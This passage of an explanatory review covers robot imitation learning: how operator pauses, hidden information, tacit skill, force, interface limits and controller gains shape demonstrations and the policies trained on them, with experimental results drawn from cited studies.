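Lazzati and colleagues found such pauses in ordinary human data. In a simulated task of opening a bottom drawer, the operator stopped for several steps when the gripper reached the handle and had to change direction. At that point, error rose sharply for a policy that used the current image, but not for one that used an older image. Across 90 tasks, an image from ten steps earlier predicted the operators' actions better than the current one, which suggests that the operators were not acting only on what the current image showed.

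### Replacing people with a script

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much such hesitation matters by changing only the demonstrator. Their main task is a simulated furniture assembly in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it and screws it in. They collected 200 demonstrations from a person and 200 from a script that chose each action from the current and previous states. Their diffusion policies also received the current and previous frames, so the script used no information that the policies lacked.

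A third set came from the same script with human-like hesitations added. The script sometimes stayed in a stage for up to 16 steps before moving on, and it repeated its alignment movements up to three times before picking up or inserting the leg. It also shifted its intermediate targets by amounts fixed at the start of each run and not given to the policy.

All the policies predicted 15 actions at a time, and the researchers varied how many the robot executed before planning again. With the person's demonstrations, the robot did best when it executed about six actions. With the plain script, it did best when it planned again after every action. When the researchers added the hesitations to the script, an intermediate number of actions was best again.

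The same contrast between human and scripted demonstrations appeared in three other simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, fitting a gear and operating kitchen fixtures. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the one between the two versions of the furniture script, because a script differs from a person in many ways besides hesitation.

The failures at short execution lengths look like the waiting problem. The robot hovered over the table leg and repeated sensible approach movements until time ran out, without closing its gripper. In the kitchen, it headed for the light switch, swerved towards a knob and collided with it. A robot can keep realigning endlessly even if no operator ever moved in a loop. One demonstration may move from position A to position B, while another, in which the operator is realigning, moves from B to A. A policy that uses only the current observation can go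 back and forth between them. Executing a chunk of actions longer than the loop carries the robot past the point where it would have turned back.

If a robot chose actions according to their true probabilities, it would rarely repeat a loop many times. Zeng and colleagues observed that once a policy had repeated a loop, it tended to keep repeating it. They attribute this to diffusion policies overfitting instead of learning the true mix of actions.

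The researchers corrected the policy in three rounds by marking where failed runs had gone wrong, letting the script take over from there, and retraining the policy with 40 of these corrections. The policy then missed fewer insertions and made fewer mistakes in screwing. But when the corrections came from the hesitating script, the endless alignment remained, because the corrections contained the same pauses and repetitions as the original data. Corrections from a human operator who hesitates in the usual places may have the same effect.

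### What a longer memory changes

If the trouble is that the policy's input doesn't show how long the robot has waited, more frames should help. Zeng and colleagues gave their furniture policies up to 20 frames, or two seconds. With the 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions to execute fell from six to one or two once the policies had 16 or more frames.

The gain in success was smaller than the change in behaviour. With 1,000 demonstrations from the hesitating script, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Each figure comes from 500 runs, so the difference is about one and a half standard errors. With 200 of these demonstrations, long-memory policies still did poorly when they executed fewer than four actions at a time. They need more demonstrations to learn from the extra information in each one.

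The advantage of reacting quickly was easier to see on real robots. In one task, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, which meant it had to stop pouring as soon as a pill fell. Each setting had 20 trials.

| Frames the policy sees | 2 actions executed | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

The second task, slipping a piece of paper into a tight plastic bag, gave a similar but weaker result. The best two-frame policy succeeded 80% of the time and the best eight-frame policy 85%.

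### The case for compounding errors

Other researchers think chunks help mainly because they keep small errors from growing. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They trained a policy on robomimic's Tool Hang task, a difficult assembly, and used it as the demonstrator for new policies. This demonstrator always gave the same action in the same state, and the new policies saw the full state, so there was no waiting time to remember and no hidden information. Executing slightly longer chunks still greatly increased success.

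Their explanation depends on stability. Suppose two runs of a robot receive the same commands but start a small distance apart. In a stable system, the gap between them shrinks by a factor ρ at every step:

gap after t steps ≤ C × ρᵗ × initial gap

Here C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, an error of 10 mm shrinks to about 1 mm in ten steps. Many robot arms behave roughly like this, because a low-level controller pulls them towards each commanded position. A policy that plans at every step keeps responding to the error in situations that its training data barely cover, and may enlarge it. If it executes a chunk instead, the error can shrink before the policy plans again. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, chunks beyond a modest length keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task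 is. The stability condition matters, because chunks worked very badly on a simulated running robot, which is not stable in this sense.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that this result reflects the small amount of data Zhang and colleagues used, which was 50 or 100 demonstrations. When Zeng and colleagues trained on only 100 demonstrations from their plain script, their own policy also did best with chunking, at four actions per chunk. With 200 or more demonstrations, the advantage of chunking disappeared. They also suggest that removing failures from the Tool Hang data may have made the demonstrator's actions there less predictable, since they estimate that it succeeded only about 70% of the time.

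Lazzati and colleagues take a position between the two. In each of 90 tasks, they measured how much better an older image predicted the operators' actions, as a sign of non-Markovian behaviour. This measure correlated little with how much chunks improved success. On some tasks, the current image predicted the actions well and chunks still helped a lot. They also proved that using an older observation limits the growth of errors as effectively as a chunk does.

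Dataset size explains much of the difference between these findings. Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues would also expect compounding errors to matter with that few. Dataset size may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues describe policies with long histories as usually very poor, while Zeng and colleagues got good results from them with more data. Neither side denies the other's mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues accept that chunks prevent robots from stalling after demonstrations with pauses. For a team with hundreds of demonstrations of a task, hesitation is probably the larger problem, although the direct comparison of the two causes used only one simulated task.

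### A memory that counts waiting as work

Memory can also make a robot misread pauses. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) tested policies whose memory covers a whole task instead of the last second or two. In one simulated task, the robot has to pick up and place a cube up to five times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 time-stamped frames, spaced evenly over the time so far.

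The researchers made the robot hold still twice for five seconds. Successful runs fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and from 44 to 10 on a similar task in which the robot swings a cube back and forth. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early. When the researchers kept the frames from these pauses out of the robot's memory, success returned to within three runs of the original level.

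The cause is the steady pace of the demonstrations, which any interruption to the operator would break. They contain almost no idle time, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second. Training does not penalise a policy for relying on elapsed time. The researchers changed only the time stamps to confirm that the policy did rely on it. When they made time appear to run 1.5 times as fast, success on the cube task fell to 18 and every failure was an early press. When they made it appear to run at half speed, the robot did extra repetitions.

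Two obvious remedies failed. A policy trained without time stamps still fell to 21 and 14 successes with the pauses, because frames of the motionless robot kept filling its memory. Adding pauses to the training demonstrations made the policy worse at counting even when nothing interrupted it. Changing the memory to keep only one frame for any stretch in which the world returned to an earlier state recovered at least half of the lost successes. However, this method relied on information that only a simulator provides, such as the exact outline of the robot and the forces on its arm. It can also treat a genuine repetition as an interruption, since putting a cube down and returning to it also restores an earlier state.

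### Pauses that mark the hard parts

Deleting pauses from demonstrations before training may also delete useful movements. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on nine simulated two-armed tasks, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations for each. The main policy often stopped moving, and this idling occurred in 84.9% of its failed runs, compared with 22.3% for a diffusion policy. Removing very small actions from the data and executing 40 actions at a time instead of 20 cut the main policy's figure to 3.5%, but often lowered overall success, probably because the small actions that look like hesitation include the careful adjustments that a grasp or an insertion needs.

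The robot's predicted actions varied much less when it was idle than when it was moving, which suggests that it kept choosing the same ineffective action rather than wavering between options. This policy's training was equivalent to minimising absolute error, which favours the median action, and the median in the plug example would produce the same behaviour. Executing 20 actions at a time did not prevent the idling, perhaps because 20 actions take only 0.4 seconds at 50 actions per second, and many pauses last longer.

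Chen and colleagues therefore kept the pauses and treated the robot's idling as a sign that it had reached a difficult point. Whenever the robot stopped for too long, their program moved it partway back towards its starting position and let the policy try again. This raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points without any new training. When a real robot hand had to insert a connector, the gain was 15 to 35 points, with 20 trials per method.

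A robot's idling is poor evidence that its operators hesitated. The real hand's training data came from a simulated expert that never paused, yet 90% of the base policy's failures involved idling. The researchers attribute this partly to differences between the simulation and the real world.

### When waiting is part of the task

A pause may be a poor way to demonstrate stopping around people, even though stopping can be the right thing to do. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 164-hour dataset in which a person shares the workspace with a teleoperated robot. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, operators held the robot still when the person came close, and the trained policy frequently collided with the person. After the researchers told operators to pull the robot's arms back instead, the policy learned to move out of the way.

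Both groups of operators presumably meant to keep the person safe, but only the retreat expressed that intention as a distinct movement. The collisions probably happened because a motionless arm gives the policy little to learn from. The frames pair a person nearby with almost no action, and they resemble the many other moments when an arm is briefly still. A retreat pairs the person's approach with a large movement that happens at no other time. Song and colleagues do not give collision rates for the two versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

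They also changed the tasks in which the person points at an object. At first, the person pointed immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot started moving before it saw the gesture. The researchers then had people wait for a random time, up to 30 seconds, before pointing. The new policy waited for the gesture, even when it came after four minutes.

The robot could learn this pause because a visible cue, a pointing hand, marked its end. The delays were random, so elapsed time didn't help predict when the pause would end. A policy without memory may even have an advantage here, because its input is the same in the fourth minute of waiting as in the first.

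## Knowledge the operator uses but the recording lacks

Demonstrations are appealing partly because people can show skills they cannot describe. This can work when the sensors record what the operator is responding to. For example, a robot can learn to wait for someone to point because its cameras record the gesture. But operators also act on information that no sensor records, such as what they see when they glance around the side of a box, or their memory of where a colleague put the screws. In those cases the recording contains the movement but not the reason for it, and more recordings of the same kind don't help.

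### Skills that people can show but not describe

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how, and may ride well with a wrong theory of balance. Polanyi argued that people attend to the whole performance and rely on its parts without focusing on them. A batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. He accepted that studies of motion could identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but thought such studies were always incomplete because a learner must also learn to coordinate those acts. This objection only partly applies to a demonstration, because the recording stores the coordinated movement.

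In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do but the person can't explain, such as balancing on a bike. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, such as an operator's knowledge that one drawer sticks. Collective tacit knowledge is a sense of what suits a social situation, such as how close to pass a stranger in a corridor. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins describes the relational kind as the key to distinguishing the three.

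Collins classifies knowledge by what keeps people from putting it into words. What a robot can learn from recordings depends on whether the stored observations and actions contain the information the person used. Knowing how to turn the wrist to free a sticking lid is somatic knowledge in Collins's terms, but a policy can copy the motion without an explanation if the joint angles capture it. If only the operator can see a block, they can easily state its position, but a policy cannot recover it from images that don't show the block.

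### A block that only the operator can see

When the operator acts on information that the policy does not receive, researchers speak of observation mismatch. Write u for the missing information. The best copy of the operator that a policy can make from the observation o alone is

π(a | o) = Σ p(u | o) × π_operator(a | o, u)

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. The policy mixes together the operator's choices from all the situations that look like o. Suppose a block lies to the robot's left half the time and to its right half the time, and nothing in the image shows which. The operator always uses the nearer arm, so the policy learns to use each arm half the time. With 100 demonstrations, the recorded share of left-arm grasps is typically within about 5 percentage points of 50%. With 10,000 it is within about half a point, so all the extra data buys is a fairer coin toss.

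*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes an experiment in which a robot had to pick up a block with whichever hand was nearer and place it. The block lay outside the robot's initial view. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways, and the team tested each resulting policy 30 times.

| How operators demonstrated | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy placed the block |
|---|---|---|
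| Standing in the scene, with the block in sight | 50% | 33% |
| Seeing only the robot's view, but knowing the position in advance | 53% | 40% |
| Seeing only the robot's view, and leaning the robot over to look first | 100% | 60% |

Restricting operators to the robot's view made almost no difference when they already knew where the block was. Arm choice improved only when the demonstrations included the search for the block, because the recorded images then showed the block before the arm moved. The improvement was 47 points (95% interval: 27 to 64). This interval covers variation between trials, but not variation from retraining the policies.

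The search seems to have helped only with choosing the arm. Assuming every successful trial used the correct arm, the policies placed the block in 10 of 15 (67%), 12 of 16 (75%) and 18 of 30 (60%) of the trials where they chose correctly. There are too few trials to tell these rates apart.

A policy can sometimes do without the missing information because something else in the observation varies with it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner whose data contain only camera recordings. The learner may still reproduce the driver's behaviour if the variables it observes carry enough of the same information. But training rewards reliance on any variable that predicts the recorded action, even one that no longer indicates the right action when the robot acts alone.

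### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a policy learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts the driver's actions so well that the policy learns to brake when the light is on. The same network learns to brake for pedestrians when the dashboard is masked out.

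Suppose a driver brakes 50 times in a 10,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time, and the brake light turns on and off one frame after the driver presses and releases the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of each braking and the frame just after it ends. That is 100 errors, or 99% accuracy. A rule based on spotting pedestrians in a blurry image might well score lower, so training favours the light. On the road, though, a policy that learned the light rule would never brake, because the light starts off and only braking turns it on.

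This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the operator's action instead of on its cause. Tests on held-out recordings don't reveal it, because the correlation holds there too. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action on the screen of the video game Pong, policies predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored fewer points. They also cite another group's experiment on driving in a realistic video game. Policies that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than policies without them, but drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as a common source of causal confusion.

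The misleading clue can also be part of the scene. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), the cup always stands next to a bowl while a person teaches a robot to make coffee, and the robot learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl. The person knows that only the cup matters, but looking for the bowl works just as well in every demonstration. Polanyi noticed a similar gap in human teaching, where someone who explains a word by pointing at examples depends on the listener's intelligence to work out what the examples have in common.

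The Maniformer team cites de Haan and colleagues on observation mismatch, but de Haan and colleagues studied a different problem that needs a different remedy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that the earlier work was concerned with how situations change once the policy takes over, not with missing information. In the driving example, the pedestrian was already in the image, so hiding the dashboard was enough. Moving the bowl between demonstrations should help for the same reason. Neither change would have given the robot the location of the unseen block.

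### When the first guess sticks

Missing information can itself produce a kind of causal confusion. Swamy and colleagues studied tasks in which the expert knows something that stays fixed throughout an attempt and that the learner could in principle discover along the way. In their simplest task, one of five options is correct. The expert knows which, but the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each choice. With a record of its past choices and the feedback, the learner should eventually find the correct option. But under many settings, the cloned learner picked an option at random and repeated it, so it was right on only a fifth of attempts even after 2,000 steps.

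The cause is that training teaches the learner to read earlier choices as the expert's. Say the expert picks the correct option 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. The learner starts by picking option 3 at random. If an expert had made that choice, it would be strong evidence for option 3, and would multiply the odds of option 3 against any other by

0.9 / 0.025 = 36

The learner then receives negative feedback. If feedback is wrong 30% of the time, this should multiply the odds of option 3 by 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Combined with the earlier factor of 36, this multiplies the odds by about 15, so they rise even though the only real evidence was against option 3. If feedback is wrong 1% of the time, the combined factor is 36 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.36, and the learner moves on from option 3. This sudden change in behaviour matches the sharp boundaries that Swamy and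 colleagues found in their simulations.

Their remedy is to let the learner act during training while an expert corrects it, or to compare its behaviour with the expert's in some other way. The learner then stops treating its own guesses as evidence of what the expert knew. In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, cloned policies did worse when they received the last five steps than when they received only the current one. Policies trained with corrections did not decline as sharply. Memory can therefore hurt a cloned policy when the demonstrator knew something that the policy must find out.

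### Hiding the answer from the operator

The factor of 36 arises only because the expert already knows the answer. If the expert had to find the correct option by trial, each choice would add no information beyond the feedback that led to it, and the factor would be 1. The recordings would also show how to search. This is a good reason to give operators only the information available to the robot, and it is consistent with the result for the unseen block.

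In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid information from the operators that the robot's cameras recorded. Operators steered an arm to push shaped pegs into matching holes while watching video from cameras on the robot's wrist. For some demonstrations, software masked the hole's shape in the operators' video. The stored images were always unmasked, and the policies had memory. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the operators' video instead of the mask. They trained policies on a square and a star, and tested them on two new shapes.

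| What operators saw | Operators' success | Policy on a plus | Policy on an ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole shape masked | 100% | 100% | 96% |

An operator who can see the hole lines up the peg and pushes it in, but one who can't has to keep turning the peg and trying again until it fits, a procedure that also works for other shapes. This searching lengthened the average demonstration from 61 to 97 steps with full view, depending on the shape, to 74 to 194 steps with the mask. Longer demonstrations provide more training data, which might explain some of the gain. Zisselman and colleagues ruled this out in a maze game by giving the policy trained on sighted players the same total number of steps, and it still did well only on familiar mazes. They did not report that comparison for the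 pegs.

They also derived a bound on how much performance the policy loses on new tasks. One of its terms grows with

√(I / m)

where m is the number of different tasks demonstrated and I is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses. Cutting that information to a quarter shrinks the term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The proof assumes a limited set of discrete actions, so for a robot arm it is only a guide. A separate term grows with the demonstrator's own errors, so hiding too much can undo the gain. Heavy noise made the operators fail in 42% of their attempts.

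Feeling for the fit is as good an example of somatic knowledge as cycling. The operators presumably had this skill when they could see the hole, but they didn't need it then, so their demonstrations hardly showed it. A recording captures only the skills that the situation makes a person use, so one made when the operator can see easily can miss the most useful skills.

### What operators see and what the policy receives

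If operators and policies do best with the same information, it seems sensible to show operators exactly what the policy will receive. The mug experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, with 18 novices and four experts, nearly tests this, because two of the three novice groups saw the robot hand as the same dots that one kind of policy received. Each policy was trained on 100 successful demonstrations, and the table shows how often it succeeded within 20 seconds.

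| Demonstrations from | Policy with scan and joint state | Policy with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who saw the ordinary hand | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Novices who saw all dots highlighted | 54.0% | 53.7% |
| Novices who saw thumb and index highlighted | 46.3% | 57.3% |
| Experts who saw the ordinary hand | 62.0% | 70.0% |

The results give mixed support for matching the robot's view to the demonstrator's. When the robot received the dots as input, the weakest set of novice demonstrations became the strongest. But demonstrations from novices who saw all the dots highlighted gained nothing, although their view matched the robot's just as closely. Demonstrations from novices who never saw a dot gained almost 9 points. The strongest set also led by only 1 point at this time limit, though it led by 14 points when the robot had half as long.

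The study is also a doubtful example of missing information. The joint state determines where the dots are, so the policy with the scan had the same information about the hand in a less convenient form. The results in the table also come from one simulated task, in which an idealised detector located the mug for the policy with dots. When the researchers moved the scan policies to a real robot, the order changed again. The policy from the thumb-and-index group succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and the one from the ordinary-hand group in 5 of 10, but ten trials each are too few to establish which is better.

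### Pressing harder without moving further

Force is the clearest example of bodily knowledge that an ordinary recording loses. Polanyi observed that a person exploring a cavity with a probe feels the contact at the probe's tip and no longer notices the pressure on the fingers. Few people could say how many newtons they use to open an earphone case. They can demonstrate the action, but a camera records the fingertip in the same place whether it presses gently or hard.

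Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, recorded this missing quantity. A person moved a robot's fingers by hand, and sensors at the base of the fingertips measured the contact force f. From the force and the observed position x, the researchers calculated a new target for each fingertip:

target = x + f / 220

A fingertip that presses on a surface with 2.2 newtons gets a target 1 cm beyond the surface. The finger cannot reach that target, so the controller turns the remaining distance into pressure, as in ALOHA, which stores the positions of the leader arms. The researchers had the robot replay each movement and recorded the replay to get images without a human hand in them.

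Across six tasks, policies trained on these targets had an average success rate of 76%, ranging from 57% for opening the earphone case to 90% for sliding a cube. Policies trained on the observed fingertip positions had success rates near zero. Their fingers usually reached the object but didn't press on it. In 23 of 30 attempts at one task, such a policy unscrewed a nut by pushing on its corners, but it never managed to grip the nut and lift it off.

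The failures came from knowledge missing in the action labels, not from observation mismatch, since both sets of policies received the measured forces as input. Even a policy that senses every force can fail if it learns to output only positions.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of force input separately. With force in the actions but not in the observations, the policy opened the earphone case in 1 of 30 attempts, compared with 17 when it also sensed force. It slid the cube successfully 17 times without force input and 27 times with it. A signal showing only whether there was contact did not replace force sensing. Adding the fingers' own positions to the input tended to make policies worse. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, found a similar effect and attributed it to causal confusion.

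So demonstrations captured something people can't put into words, but only after the researchers had worked out which quantity to measure and fitted sensors for it.

### Judgements that build up over time

Some of the operator's knowledge is in the recording but spread over many moments. In *BEAC* (Tahara and Matsubara, 2025), three people used a robot arm with a claw to dig out a rock buried in sand. They felt scaled forces through the control device and gradually formed an idea of where the rock was. A single force reading can't show the rock's location, because sand and rock both push back. After ten demonstrations, ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded 5% of the time.

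Their method changed both the demonstration and the model. The arm searched through the sand automatically while the operator watched and pressed a button when it was time to dig. The policy had a memory, which the researchers trained to predict earlier and later sensor readings as well as actions. The full method succeeded 80% of the time. The rate was 35% without the sensor predictions, 20% with the button but no memory, and 15% with memory but no button. These tests were small, but a simulation with a scripted demonstrator produced the same ranking, with success rates ranging from 6% for ordinary cloning to 88% for the full method.

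The button lets operators record a tacit judgement. They can mark the moment when the rock's position became clear, even if they cannot explain what made it clear. The operators also rated their mental effort lower, at an average of 2.3 out of 5 compared with 4.0 when they searched by hand.

Collective knowledge is harder to capture this way, and none of the experiments above tested it. A recording can show that an operator passed one metre from someone, but it probably won't show what would have made half a metre acceptable, such as a crowded room or a long friendship.

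Asking operators which cues they use may not reveal what the recording lacks, because people can misidentify the cues they respond to. In experiments Polanyi describes, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came before an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. A safer test is to take a cue away and see whether the operator can still do the task. The Maniformer team recommends limiting operators to the robot's own camera views for this reason. This removes what operators can see directly, but an operator who watched a colleague set out the blocks still knows where they are.

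## Mismatch between the human body, the control device and the robot

Even when an operator sees only what the robot's cameras see, their body differs from the robot's. The robot may have a shorter reach, different joints and no waist, and the operator controls it through a device that has its own limits. Roboticists call the task of matching one body's movements to another's the correspondence problem, a term from Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn's work on imitation in animals and machines.

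*Leveraging Haptic Feedback to Improve Data Quality and Quantity* (Cuan, Okamura and Khansari, 2022) describes teleoperation as free of the mismatch between human and robot bodies, because the recorded actions are already the robot's own. But the operator still has to work around the mismatch during the recording, and the resulting movements, however awkward, become part of the demonstration.

### Where a workaround enters a single reach

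An operator might use a hand controller to make a robot pick up a cup behind a jug. With their own arm, they would lean forward and reach over the jug in one movement. The robot has no waist, and its elbow would be close to its limit if it reached that way, so the operator moves the gripper around the side instead. This detour comes from the mismatch between the human body and the robot.

Halfway through a turn, the operator's wrist reaches its limit. They release a button so that the robot stops following, turn the wrist back, press the button again and carry on. The recording now contains a pause in mid-air caused by the mismatch between the body and the control device, not by anything to do with the cup or the jug.

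When the operator reaches for the cup, the gripper hangs 1 cm below the commanded height because the arm's motors are soft, so the operator aims 1 cm above the handle. A policy trained on the commanded positions will also aim high, which is right for this arm but wrong for a stiffer one. If the policy is trained on the positions the gripper actually reached, it will aim at the handle, and this arm will end up 1 cm too low.

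The operator grasps the cup, so the team keeps the recording. A policy trained on many such recordings will reproduce most of the detour.

### Guiding the arm by hand

In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm by hand instead of using a control device. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, compared this method with two forms of teleoperation. In one, the gripper copied the movements of a virtual-reality controller. In the other, the operator set the gripper's direction and speed with a desktop device called a SpaceMouse.

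One person, who had practised equally with all three methods, recorded 100 demonstrations of each task with each method, switching after every ten. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on each set and tested it 20 times, including 10 in conditions outside the range of the training data. Guiding the arm gave by far the best policy for opening a drawer. It also gave the best policy for picking up a glass and turning it over, with a 70% success rate, but did worse than teleoperation for pressing the pump of a hand sanitiser.

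The pump task failed because the robot reached the pump but did not press hard enough when it replayed the demonstration. A person who moves a passive arm issues no commands, so the robot has to replay the movement afterwards to produce actions. At each step, Li, Cui and Sadigh stored the difference between the demonstrated position and the robot's current one as the action. As in the *DexForce* experiments, positions alone do not capture the force the person applied. The researchers then replayed the movement a second time and added the errors from the first replay to the commands. This pressed the pump down but made the recorded actions very jerky.

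On the other two tasks, the guided recordings were more consistent. Turning the glass over brings the arm close to its joint limits, which a person holding the arm can feel. The guided paths largely overlapped there, while the paths from teleoperation attempts spread widely. That spread came from people struggling with the device, so a method that sets stiffness from variance would set the wrong stiffness.

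Twelve students also tried all three methods. Guiding the arm took them less practice and was less frustrating but more tiring, and most would choose teleoperation for large-scale data collection. Headsets are physically demanding too. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, operators worked for an average of 62 minutes at a flat screen before they felt discomfort, and 19 minutes in a headset. The headset average excludes the two shortest of nine sessions, at 3 and 8 minutes, and falls to about 16 minutes if they are included.

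As a compromise, Li, Cui and Sadigh combined a small number of guided demonstrations with a larger number from the virtual-reality controller. With 100 demonstrations in total, the glass policy succeeded 75% of the time, only one more success in 20 attempts than with 100 guided demonstrations. The clearer benefit is that the person has less lifting to do.

### Switching, delay and touch

Robots with a waist and wheels have more moving parts than an operator has hands. If one controller serves all of them, the operator has to switch modes to move the base, then the waist, then the arm. *Hidden Variables* timed 30 attempts at each of two tasks with three arrangements.

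| Who or what controls the body parts | Picking up an item from the floor | Wiping two spots on a table |
|---|---|---|
| Hand controllers for everything | 35.7 s | 27.0 s |
| Same, but the computer positions the waist | 26.7 s | 19.3 s |
| Same, and the headset steers the base and head | 16.7 s | 15.3 s |

The last arrangement cut the median time by 53% on one task and 43% on the other. The experiment measured only operators, but robomimic's policies closely reproduced their operators' slowness, so a robot trained on the faster recordings would probably be faster too.

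Delay also makes operators overshoot, wait and correct. In a simplified model, the operator waits for

total delay = command link + processing + slowest body part + video

If the link takes 20 milliseconds, processing 10, the arm 60, the gripper 150 and the video 80, the total delay is 260 milliseconds. The arm and gripper move at the same time, so only the slower gripper counts, and a faster arm would not shorten the delay. In a simulated test, operators took about 13 seconds to bring a gripper to a 2 cm target. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay doubled that to 26 seconds, and adding 800 raised it to 62. Below about 100 milliseconds, people hardly notice the delay, and shortening it further saves little time.

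Some filters that smooth an operator's commands take less than 0.01 milliseconds to compute but delay the motion by more than 200 milliseconds at certain frequencies, so a team can easily overlook them as the source of a delay.

Most hand controllers also don't let the operator feel contact. Cuan and colleagues made a controller vibrate more strongly as the force on the robot's wrist increased. Nine professional operators spent one day opening office doors with the vibration and one day without. The researchers kept only the data from the six who followed the instructions. The operators' success rate was 9.5% higher with vibration.

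The researchers then trained policies on equal amounts of data from each condition. On right-hinged doors, which the operators found easier, the policies succeeded 79% of the time with vibration data and 78% without. On left-hinged doors, the policy trained on vibration data did 24% better. Across all doors, the improvement was 11%.

These policies received only camera images, so the operators had information that the policies lacked. That was harmful when operators knew the position of an unseen block or the shape of a hole, probably because they used this knowledge to decide what to do. But the operators at the doors would have pressed the latch anyway, and the vibration helped them press it more cleanly and let go sooner.

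### Softer motors, larger errors and better policies

Even a perfect command doesn't produce a perfect movement, because a controller has to convert it into motor torque. In a common design,

torque = K_p × (commanded angle − actual angle) − K_d × velocity

Engineers call a joint's stiffness (K_p) and damping (K_d) its gains. A compliant joint has a low K_p and gives way easily. An overdamped joint has a high K_d for its stiffness, so it approaches its target slowly and doesn't overshoot.

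In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) asked which gains make a robot's commands easiest to learn from. Operators move differently with different gains, so ordinary recordings can't isolate the effect of the gains on learning. They therefore took simulated demonstrations stored as torques and, for each pair of gains, calculated the commanded angles that would produce the same torques. This changed the commands while keeping the movements nearly identical.

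Suppose a momentarily still joint needs a torque of 2 newton-metres. If the joint is stiff, with a K_p of 200, the command must be 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) beyond the joint's actual angle. If it is soft, with a K_p of 20, the command must be 5.7 degrees beyond it. Commands for the soft joint range more widely, and policies predicted them less accurately. But a one-degree error produces only a tenth as much unwanted torque in the soft joint as in the stiff one. Even if the policy's errors were three times as large for the soft joint, the unwanted torque would be 30% of that in the stiff joint.

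In all six simulated tasks, compliant and overdamped gains gave significantly higher success rates than the other settings, although the imitation error was higher. Choosing the controller with the lowest imitation error would therefore have led to more failures. In another test, which replayed fixed sequences of commands with random errors added, soft, heavily damped arms stayed near the intended path, while stiff ones left it and failed.

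The result also held on a real arm, where the researchers recorded 100 teleoperated demonstrations at each of four extreme combinations of gains. The sluggish response of compliant, overdamped gains did not hamper operators as long as they could adjust how far the robot moved for a given hand movement. In 1,297 attempts to push a box, 12 people did at least as well with these gains as with stiff ones. Stiff gains still seem to be the norm, since Bronars and colleagues found that the achieved positions follow the commands closely in DROID and several other large datasets.

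This appears to conflict with Khalil and colleagues' peg-insertion test, in which a constantly soft arm did far worse than a stiff one. The difference may come from what each team recorded. Bronars and colleagues recorded commands, which included the extra lead that a soft joint needs. Khalil and colleagues recorded people holding a gripper, so their data contained only the positions the gripper had reached, and a soft arm that aims for those positions falls short. Bronars and colleagues warn that methods based on human video or wearable devices generally assume that the robot will track such positions perfectly.

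Stiffness also affects how well an operator can perform the task. In *Hidden Variables*, an experienced operator opened a door in 83% of 30 attempts when the arm stiffly held its commanded position, and in all 30 when it yielded to contact. In representative recordings, the peak force on the door was 120.5 newtons with the stiff arm and 34.6 with the yielding one.

### A robot that misreads its own posture

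Each joint has a sensor that measures its angle from a zero point, and the policy receives these readings. If a shoulder's zero point is off by 2 degrees, a hand 60 cm away is about 2 cm from the position calculated from the readings. When the Maniformer team ran a policy on a robot whose zero points differed from those of the robot used to record the data, all 30 trials failed.

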